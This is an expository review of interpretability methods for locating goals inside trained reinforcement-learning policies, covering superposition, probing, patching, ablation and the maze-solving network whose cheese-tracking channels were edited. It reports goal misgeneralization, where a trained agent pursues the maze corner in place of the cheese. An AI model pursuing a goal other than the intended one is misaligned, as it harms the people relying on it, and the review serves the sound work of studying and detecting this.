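# Finding Goals Inside Trained Policies: Neurons, Channels and Learned Features

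## What counts as a goal inside a policy, and what units one can look at

In reinforcement learning, a neural network acts in an environment, such as a maze or a video game, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes to probabilities over its possible actions. Nobody writes a goal into a policy, and its behaviour in training may be consistent with several goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In training, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay near the top-right corner of the maze, so going to the cheese and going to the corner were nearly the same behaviour. When the cheese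 was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, offers another kind of evidence. If the network holds a record of its target while it runs, a researcher may be able to read that record and change it. To do so, the researcher must decide where in the network to look and what units to examine. This choice matters because, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out, wrong assumptions about a network's basic units doom the analysis built on them.

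### The units

When a network processes an observation, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which one pushes boxes onto targets, on an 8×8 board. Each of the agent's convolutional layers keeps a state of 32 channels on an 8×8 grid, or 2,048 activations, and each grid position corresponds to a square of the board. The layer that Mini and colleagues examined in the maze network is sixteen times larger, with 128 channels on a 16×16 grid.

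A neuron is one coordinate of the layer's activation vector: here, one channel at one position. A channel is the whole 8×8 sheet of neurons that apply the same weights at every position. If the layer uses 3×3 filters, the neuron of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) computes

$$a_k(x,y)=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{c=1}^{32}\;\sum_{i,j=-1}^{1}w_{k,c,i,j}\,u_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where *u* is the layer's input (also 32 channels, say) and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. All 64 neurons of the channel share the same 288 weights *w* and the same constant *b*. This sharing makes a channel a natural place to look for a location. A channel that responds to a target in one square will mostly respond to it in any other, and the sheet then works as a map with a bright spot on the target. There are exceptions. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding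 RL Vision*, analysed a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must dodge hazards and collect a coin. One of its coin detectors also responded to the agent's speed, which the game paints into the top-left corner of the screen.

A direction is a list of weights, one per activation, for taking a weighted sum of the activations. At a single square of the 8×8 layer, a direction *v* has 32 entries, and the product *v*·*a*(*x*, *y*) measures how far the activations point along it. If one entry of *v* is 1 and the rest are 0, the direction is a channel. Inspecting the channels therefore covers only 32 of infinitely many directions.

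A feature is a property of the input or of the planned behaviour that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of the activations a feature and require further evidence to establish what it means. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. Features are more appealing than neurons as units largely because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

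Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have no grid of channels. Their layers pass information through a residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original input embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In theory, one could rotate the coordinates of this stream without changing the model's behaviour, so a single coordinate should have no special meaning. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that this prediction fails in practice and tentatively attributed the failure to the optimiser.

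The layer matters as well as the kind of unit. Hilton and colleagues found most of their interpretable features in the third of five convolutional layers, which locates objects, and had much more trouble in the other layers. They also needed a network trained on varied levels. Two researchers judged on average 20% of the examined features interpretable in a network trained on 100 fixed levels, and about 84% in one trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues present these subjective ratings as illustrative only. Still, a search using any kind of unit can fail because the network memorised its levels.

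### Location, plan and value

Researchers use the phrase "goal representation" for three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A network can represent the target's location, such as where the cheese or the coin is. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that do this in the maze network. A network can also represent a plan, meaning the route or the moves by which the agent will get there. To look for plans in Sokoban, Bush and colleagues checked whether the activations encode, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. The correct directions aren't known until the episode is over, so activations that encode them contain information about the agent's future and not just the layout of the board.

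The third candidate is the value placed on an outcome. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train the network to output a value function alongside the policy. This function estimates total future reward, with later rewards discounted, meaning they count for less. In CoinRun the only reward is the coin, so the value output amounts to a discounted probability of finishing the level. Hilton and colleagues found that it rose from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw, one of the game's hazards.

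A single network can encode both locations and plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that navigates grids. Simple classifiers recovered the agent's position, the goal's position and sequences of several planned moves from the model's activations. The activations preserved more of the layout and the longer plans before the model reasoned about its move, but encoded the next action more precisely afterwards.

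Location is probably the easiest of the three to spot and the weakest evidence of what a policy pursues. A policy must also locate objects it avoids and landmarks it merely steers by. The CoinRun layer, for example, contains a coin detector and a buzzsaw detector, and each produces a bright spot on its object. Someone who didn't know the game could not tell from the two maps alone which object the agent collects and which it dodges.

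To separate these cases one has to follow what the detection leads to. Hilton and colleagues used attribution, a method that divides a network's output among its activations. With *F*(*a*) for the value output as a function of the layer's activations *a*, each activation receives its share of

$$a\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the shares add up to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0). Coins usually received positive shares and enemies negative ones, which is what one would hope for. But a buzzsaw channel received both signs at two neighbouring positions. Hilton and colleagues suspect correlated scenery. Suppose the value should rise by 2% at the end of a level, where a coin and a long wall always appear together. The network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and almost nothing in its behaviour would differ.

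Langosco and colleagues had the same problem with their own CoinRun agent. They found the signs hard to interpret, so they used the magnitudes instead, which were large for the wall at the end of the level and only occasionally large for the coin. This suggested that the wall mattered more to the value output, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered too.

### Four tests

Most of the evidence about goals in policies comes from probes, activation patching, ablation and steering vectors. Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates correlations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Probes supply correlations, while the other three methods are interventions. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues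 judged that the wording of roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. For the push direction in Sokoban, a linear probe takes the 32 activations *g* at a square and computes a score *w*·*g* for each of five answers (up, down, left, right, never), using 160 parameters in total. The probe is deliberately small because a powerful enough one could compute the answer itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that the restriction to simple functions keeps the exercise from becoming trivial. As a control, Bush and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If the probe on the activations does far better, the network has computed part of the answer.

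Such a result shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that later layers use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required. It can also be unclear whose goal the probe has found. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports on a six-layer transformer that learned to predict recorded goal-directed behaviour. Linear probes recovered the current subgoal with accuracy that rose from 30% to about 50% midway through the network. But this was the subgoal of the recorded agent, which the transformer might or might not pursue when left to act.

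*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a broader objection, that many different networks can realise the same goal and so share no trace for a probe to find. It supports this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring goals from weights. Probing a policy is easier, because the probe reads activations within a single network on known inputs and has to find only how that network stores, say, a location.

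Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a run on another input. To test a channel in the 8×8 layer, one could run the policy on a board with the target on the left and save the channel's activations. One would then run the policy on a board that differs only in having the target on the right, overwriting the channel with the saved values. If the action probabilities move towards those of the first board, the channel carries some of the difference between the two boards, and changing it is enough to shift those probabilities. The test does not cover features the two boards share, such as the walls.

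A channel can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions of patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the original activations are necessary for it. If two channels both locate the target and either is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

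*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formalizes a related difference between patching and ablation. Suppose component *i* contributes β<sub>i</sub>α<sub>i</sub>(*x*) to the output on input *x*. Patching from input *A* into input *B* shifts the output by β<sub>i</sub>(α<sub>i</sub>(*A*) − α<sub>i</sub>(*B*)), while deleting the component on *B* removes β<sub>i</sub>α<sub>i</sub>(*B*). A component that is active on *A* but inactive on *B* therefore has a large patching effect and no deletion effect.

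Patching a single direction, rather than a whole component, can change the output as predicted even if the network never used that direction to represent anything. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), this can happen when the direction is the sum of two unrelated parts: one that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect downstream, and one that can affect the output but does not normally represent the property.

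Ablation sets a component's activations to zero or to another uninformative value, such as their average. If the agent then performs worse, the network depended on something in that component. Hilton and colleagues ablated the buzzsaw direction in CoinRun by editing the following layer's weights to ignore it, which was close to zeroing one channel. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16%. This indicates that the damage was specific to buzzsaws, because general damage would have raised both rates. The ablation also shows that the agent used the detector to avoid buzzsaws, which the activation map could not show.

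However, the ablation was incomplete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. Such backups make an important component look dispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in language models where other components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation also removes everything a component carries and can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, so a drop in performance alone does not identify what the component did.

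A steering vector *v* is added to a network's activations *a* to change its behaviour, giving *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute *v* by subtracting the activations on one input from those on another, such as the same maze with and without cheese. If behaviour shifts with α, the researcher can use *v* to influence it. Joshi and colleagues insist that this does not make *v* a variable in the network's own computation, because the vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut the network does not normally use. They would want evidence that the same vector works on other kinds of input and affects only the concept in question.

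### The order of work

These limits suggest choosing a unit first, then finding candidates, testing them by intervention, and only then measuring how often an edit redirects the agent or how goal-directed the whole system is. Bush and colleagues followed a similar order: they used probes, then studied how the decoded plans form, and then intervened on the plans.

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and they cite evidence for both distributed and single-unit representations. Experimenters could still decode what an animal's task involved from its prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons. In image networks, however, researchers have found single units that have a clear meaning and change the output when manipulated. If a channel tracks the target, it is therefore worth checking whether the rest of the layer carries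 the same information. It is also worth checking whether a successful probe would have worked as well on only a few channels.

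## Why a single neuron can mislead: superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and the CoinRun coin detector that also responded to the agent's speed is a mild example. Suppose a neuron fires when the target is on the left and also when an enemy is near. Its activation doesn't show which is present, and zeroing it to remove the goal will also weaken the agent's response to enemies.

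The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. The features then cannot each have their own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings in 2016 and 2018, and credits Olah and colleagues with developing it in 2020 into a hypothesis about networks in general. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small and artificial enough that every feature was known in advance.

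### The toy model

The input to the toy model is a list *x* of *n* numbers, each of which stands for one feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* hidden neurons, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column *W<sub>i</sub>* of the matrix is the direction on which the network stores feature *i*, and the network uses the same direction to read the feature back. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance *I<sub>i</sub>* that the experimenter assigns to each feature:

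$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Elhage and colleagues compared this network with one that lacked the ReLU. Both had 20 features and five hidden neurons, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. The linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when features were active all the time. As features became sparser, it stored more than five along directions that were no longer all at right angles, starting with the less important features.

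*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest possible case, which shows why sparsity matters. A network has one neuron to represent two features, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It could store one feature and always read the other as 0, for an expected squared error of *p*. Or it could store one as +1 and the other as −1, and read positive activations as the first feature and negative ones as the second. This fails only when both features are on and cancel out, so the expected error is 2*p*². If each feature is on 5% of the time, sharing the neuron cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005, but sharing is worse if each is on more than half the time.

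The ReLU recovers about 95% of each feature's variance at *p* = 0.05, while the best linear readout recovers 50% however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe for a goal therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent.

With many equally important features the directions settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 features and 30 neurons, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature got:

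$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where *Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* is *W<sub>i</sub>* scaled to length 1. The values clustered at 1/2, where two features point in opposite directions, at 2/3, where three form a triangle, and at a few other fractions such as 3/4 (a tetrahedron) and 2/5 (a pentagon). The researchers expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry.

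The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Where there was room, features that tended to occur together got directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together overlapped. If policies do the same, features that share a neuron will rarely appear in the same frame. A researcher who tests the neuron on one type of level might then see only one of its meanings.

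### Three features in two neurons

The triangle is small enough to check by hand. Its three features lie on the unit vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. As in the toy model, the two neurons can take negative values, and the readout for each feature is the ReLU of the dot product of its vector and the activations. The table gives the three readouts for several inputs, first with the layer intact and then with one neuron set to zero.

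| Features on | Activations | Intact | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the other two readings are −0.5 and the ReLU sets them to zero. When features 2 and 3 are both active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are equally active, the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

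Zeroing neuron 1 erases feature 1, but the neuron isn't specific to that feature. The same ablation cuts feature 2's reading from 1 to 0.75 and erases features 2 and 3 entirely when they occur together. If feature 1 were an agent's target and the other two were hazards, the agent would stop detecting its target and also respond less to the hazards, and its score would not separate the two effects. Zeroing neuron 2 instead makes the readings for features 2 and 3 identical, so the agent would still detect a hazard but couldn't tell which one.

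A better choice of direction would not solve this, since neuron 1 already lies exactly along feature 1. Elhage and colleagues note that, with superposition, one can't simply remove a direction, even if it is known to belong to a feature. A more selective edit would first decode how strongly feature 1 is on and then subtract only that much of its vector. When only feature 2 is on, the decoded value is zero, so the edit would change nothing. Doing this in a real network requires knowing the feature vectors, which sparse autoencoders are designed to learn.

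### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also respond to several features even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, a layer of two neurons can store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which is the one-neuron-per-feature arrangement rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features. If neuron 1 is zeroed, the readings no longer show which feature is on, because both come out at 0.5 in either case.

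Yet the two vectors are at right angles, so they don't overlap. A linear readout recovers both features exactly, even when they are on together, and removing feature 1's direction leaves feature 2 untouched. The researcher only has to find the right pair of axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features, which must overlap and still allow recovery, rather than by how neurons respond. They add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from a shortage of neurons and how much from rotation or accidents of training.

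Researchers can also easily give a neuron a meaning it doesn't have, because they often label it by the inputs that activate it most. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random directions produced coherent-looking sets of top-activating inputs about as often as trained neurons did.

The evidence for superposition is less direct in large networks than in toy models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the corresponding row of the model's output matrix as its direction. Such a model must fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The rows overlapped, and their average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's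 width, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence about the output matrix, but tokens outnumber dimensions by design. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis did not measure the intermediate layers, where one would look for a planned move or a target. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in language models a hypothesis. They also say it is not inevitable, because it depends on what the architecture permits.

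### When features line up with neurons

Some architectures encourage features to line up with neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, it turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activations by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the two results differ, the neuron axes are special, and researchers say the layer has a privileged basis.

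This favours keeping features on separate neurons. If two features share a neuron, the threshold applies to their sum, and the network can't suppress a faint trace of one without affecting the other. Element-wise gates, which multiply each neuron by a separate number, have a similar effect because they can keep one feature and erase another only if the two are on different neurons. The Sokoban agent's recurrent layers use such gates, which makes its individual channels more likely to represent single features.

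A single neuron can represent several features. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When features were very sparse, the neurons became polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several features. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature, while some others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron seems to represent only its main feature if one examines just its strongest activations, so the weak ones are worth checking too.

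A transformer's residual stream has no such element-wise step, but special coordinates still appear there, and they seem to come from training. Elhage and colleagues (2023) ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and attributed the coordinates to the optimiser, Adam, which rescales the update to each coordinate separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter language model that was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and had no privileged basis in its stream.

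Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in effect test the whole idea within one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer of the model contains an MLP, a block that computes a set of neurons with an element-wise nonlinearity and then mixes them through a matrix into an output for the residual stream. The researchers measured how few units the model needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They kept the highest-scoring units, replaced all others with their average activation, and checked whether the model still ranked the right verb above the wrong one.

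Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output units, although the output is just a linear function of the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons have a privileged basis. With a better method for scoring units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, which was as compact a circuit as they could get from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each of the 200 may still have several meanings, because neurons that help produce one behaviour can also take part in many others.

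This suggests that neurons or channels may work quite well as units of analysis for policies. Convolutional policies usually have ReLUs or gates, and a simple game has far fewer things to represent than human language does. The target also matters in nearly every episode, and in the toy models the important features were the last to enter superposition.

There is also reason to expect superposition in policies. DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, chose the game Ms. Pacman partly because it has many features to track but few that matter at any moment, which should encourage superposition. DuPlessie assumes superposition in the network rather than measuring it, but the reasoning is sound. Even an important feature can be sparse. On an 8×8 board with one target, "the target is here" is true of one square in 64. We can't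 tell from theory which pressure is stronger in a given policy.

### Agents that played through a few neurons

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports policies that used very few neurons. Norton trained agents on Atari games with a standard network of three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 64 ReLU neurons each, and outputs for policy and value. In one of the two conditions, Norton set the convolutional layers to random weights and froze them, so training could change only the later layers. Nothing in the training objective rewarded sparsity.

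Norton counted a neuron as active if its average activation exceeded 0.01. Norton's headline result for deterministic Pong is that agents with frozen convolutional layers used 1 to 3 of the 64 neurons in the first fully connected layer, compared with 55 to 64 when training also updated the convolutional layers. In the run-by-run results, however, five deterministic agents used 3 to 8 neurons and finished training with scores between +16 and +20, where +21 is a perfect win. The agents with only one or two active neurons had trained with sticky actions, where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, and they lost on average, with scores from −0.9 to −11.5. So Norton shows agents playing Pong well with as few as three active neurons, but not with fewer.

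Networks with 32, 64 and 128 neurons in the layer all solved Pong using between 3 and 14 of them. The number used varied more between random seeds than with width, so it was not a fixed share of the layer. Harder games needed more neurons: 19 to 26 for deterministic Breakout and 42 for Space Invaders.

Norton zeroed all but the active neurons and found that play was almost unchanged. One three-neuron agent's score went from +15.2 to +14.8. When Norton zeroed the active neurons instead, every Pong agent scored −21, a complete loss.

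The first result is more informative, because a neuron that fires rarely but at a critical moment could have an average activation below 0.01, and the ablation shows that such neurons did not matter much. The second result is almost unavoidable. All information from the screen passes through this layer, so an agent without any of its active neurons is nearly blind and loses at Pong. In trained networks, the same ablation removed the whole layer and also lowered the score to −21.

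Still, removing active neurons may barely change the score, as in Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. One agent scored 22.0 with its four active neurons and 21.9 without them. Always pressing "up" gets about 65% of the best possible score, and the agent had learned to do little else. A researcher who looked only at activity might have given those neurons a meaning.

Finding out what individual neurons do requires removing them one at a time. Norton reports that one neuron in a strong three-neuron Pong agent had nearly the same activation whether the agent moved up, moved down or stayed put, yet zeroing it cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton concludes that this neuron encodes value, while the other two mainly select actions.

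The label is doubtful because the value output isn't used to choose moves after training. The lost points must therefore have come through the policy output. One of the two supposed action neurons also correlated with value about as strongly (0.513 against 0.516). The three neurons together predicted the value output with an R² of 0.993, while the best single neuron reached 0.267 with a linear fit.

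Norton counts about five relevant variables in Pong: two each for the ball's position and velocity, and one for the position of the agent's paddle. Three neurons are too few for each variable to have its own, so they must hold combinations of variables or leave some out. Norton could therefore use the neuron basis to find where the information passes, but not to find a neuron that stands for the ball. Knowing where the information passes was enough to identify a small set of units that controls the agent.

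Ordinary policies may not be similar, because researchers normally train all the layers. Norton suggests that a frozen random layer offers only a few useful directions, and that neurons that don't pick up any of them become inactive, whereas trainable layers can learn to give every neuron useful input. This mechanism is unproven, but the trained Breakout agents do look redundant. In the best of them, 51 first-layer neurons were active, while the second layer's activity varied along the equivalent of only 3.6 independent directions, compared with roughly 10 to 17 in the frozen agents. This measure gives most weight to the largest variations, so it could miss many faint features. Taken at face value, though, it indicates a network that spreads a few strong signals over many neurons, which is closer to the rotated basis than to superposition. Zeroing a single neuron in such a network would probably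 do little, even if the signal it carries were essential.

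## Finding and editing the channels that track a target: the maze-solving policy

Zeroing a unit may do little if other units carry the same signal, but writing a new value into it can still change what the agent does. In 2023, Mini and colleagues edited units this way in the maze-solving network. As far as they knew, nobody had pinpointed a goal representation in a trained policy before. They identified candidate goals from the agent's behaviour and looked for channels that track one of them. They then tested those channels by activation patching and edited them to send the agent elsewhere.

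### A network with two candidate goals

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each timestep it receives a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: four moves and staying put. It has no memory. The agent appears in the image as a mouse, and an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained the network with the cheese on a random free square of the 5×5 region in the top-right corner. They trained 14 other networks in the same way, with regions from 1×1 to 15×15.

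When the cheese is elsewhere and the agent still goes to the corner, Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. An agent that got stuck against walls would have failed in a different way. To separate the two failures, they compare two explanations of a trajectory ξ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\xi)=\sum_R p(\xi\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\xi)=\sum_d p(\xi\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

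*p*<sub>agt</sub> averages over reward functions *R* that an optimising agent might pursue, and *p*<sub>dev</sub> averages over policies *d* that need not be directed at any goal. The weights η are prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and *p*<sub>agt</sub> exceeds *p*<sub>dev</sub> on average over its trajectories. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies regardless of what the network computes internally.

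With a 1×1 region, the cheese is always in the corner. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze project, found that the network trained this way never makes a detour to reach cheese. Agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but they were still drawn to the corner until the region was quite large. This surprised Langosco and colleagues, because an agent that goes to the corner of a 5×5 region will often miss the cheese. The 5×5 network therefore fits neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner", which made it a good network to study more closely.

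### Predicting which way the agent will go

Mini and colleagues started with decision squares, their term for the point where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. The mazes have no loops, so each has at most one decision square. The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 corner, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is also the accuracy of always predicting that it will. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

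| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the agent is less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances is larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. By itself, it predicts the choice with 77.3% accuracy, and its coefficient was negative in all 13 networks that Mini and colleagues compared. The agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but would not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another.

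The third distance is more surprising, because an optimal agent's choice would depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on how close it looks through a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is weaker, since the two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886 and dropping either lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across the 13 networks, the coefficient for the straight-line distance was zero in three and slightly positive in one.

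The regression gives two targets to look for inside the network and indicates that the choice between them depends on the maze. But it gets more than a sixth of the mazes wrong, and in some mazes the agent settles somewhere that is neither the cheese nor the corner.

### Channels that follow the cheese

The team then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16×16 activations each. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese and slightly negative ones elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it. Grietzer then zeroed the whole channel. Over dozens of mazes, this made the agent a little less drawn to the cheese and had no other visible effect. The team inspected the rest the same way and found eleven channels that track the cheese.

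Picking channels by eye is quick, but it finds only those that individually look like a map. If the network also stored the cheese's location as a combination of channels, each of them might look like noise. The method also has no threshold, so someone else might have picked nine or fourteen channels.

### Resampling from other mazes

If the eleven channels affect behaviour only by encoding where the cheese is, overwriting them with activations from a maze with different walls but the same cheese location should not change the agent's behaviour. Activations from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were at that other location.

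Mini and colleagues tested this on 200 mazes. When the transplanted activations came from a maze with a different cheese location, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the location was the same. The channels therefore carry the location, and later layers use it. The channels must also carry something else that affects behaviour, because some actions changed even when the location was the same. The agent treated the transplanted location much as it treats real cheese, going there if it was near the corner and ignoring it if it was far away.

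In a second test, the researchers used 30 mazes and measured the average change in action probabilities over all free squares, for the eleven channels and for eleven others picked at random as a control.

| Channels replaced | Same cheese location | Random cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, only the cheese-tracking channels were sensitive to the location. But about 70% of their effect remained even when the location matched, and this alone exceeded the effect of the random channels. Mini and colleagues, who had expected a clearer result, suggest that the channels they selected happened to be influential, and that averaging over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. The second explanation is convincing, because much of a maze offers only one sensible way to go. The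 test at decision squares avoids this problem, but it had no random-channel control, so we can't tell whether 11% is unusually high for eleven channels.

### Writing in a new target

Mini and colleagues then set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square. They left the other 32,767 activations unchanged and ran the remaining layers normally. The agent often went towards the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. Also replacing the rest of the channel with its typical background value of about −0.2 made little difference, which suggests that the positive spot carries most of the information.

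The edit worked well for targets in the upper right and less well elsewhere. In a discussion of the results, a member of the team guessed that in the largest mazes it would succeed about half the time when the target was in the top-left corner and 14% of the time when it was in the bottom-right.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. If the shortest path to a square takes *t* steps, and the policy gives probability π(*a<sub>i</sub>* | *s<sub>i</sub>*) to the correct action at step *i*, the measure is

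$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. For three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71. Without the root, distant squares would score low merely because a longer path multiplies more numbers below 1.

The researchers removed the cheese from the maze, targeted each square in turn and averaged the results. On 13×13 mazes, the average per-step probability was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. If every step of a ten-step path had these probabilities, the agent would walk straight to the target about twice as often in the second case (2.6% of the time) as in the first (1.3%). Both percentages are low partly because any detour counts as a failure, even if the agent eventually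 reaches the target.

The absolute score also includes squares the agent would have approached anyway, such as those on the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues therefore divided the score after an edit by the score of the unmodified policy. The ratio was above 1 on average at every distance from the path to the corner, so the edit helped even where the final probability was low.

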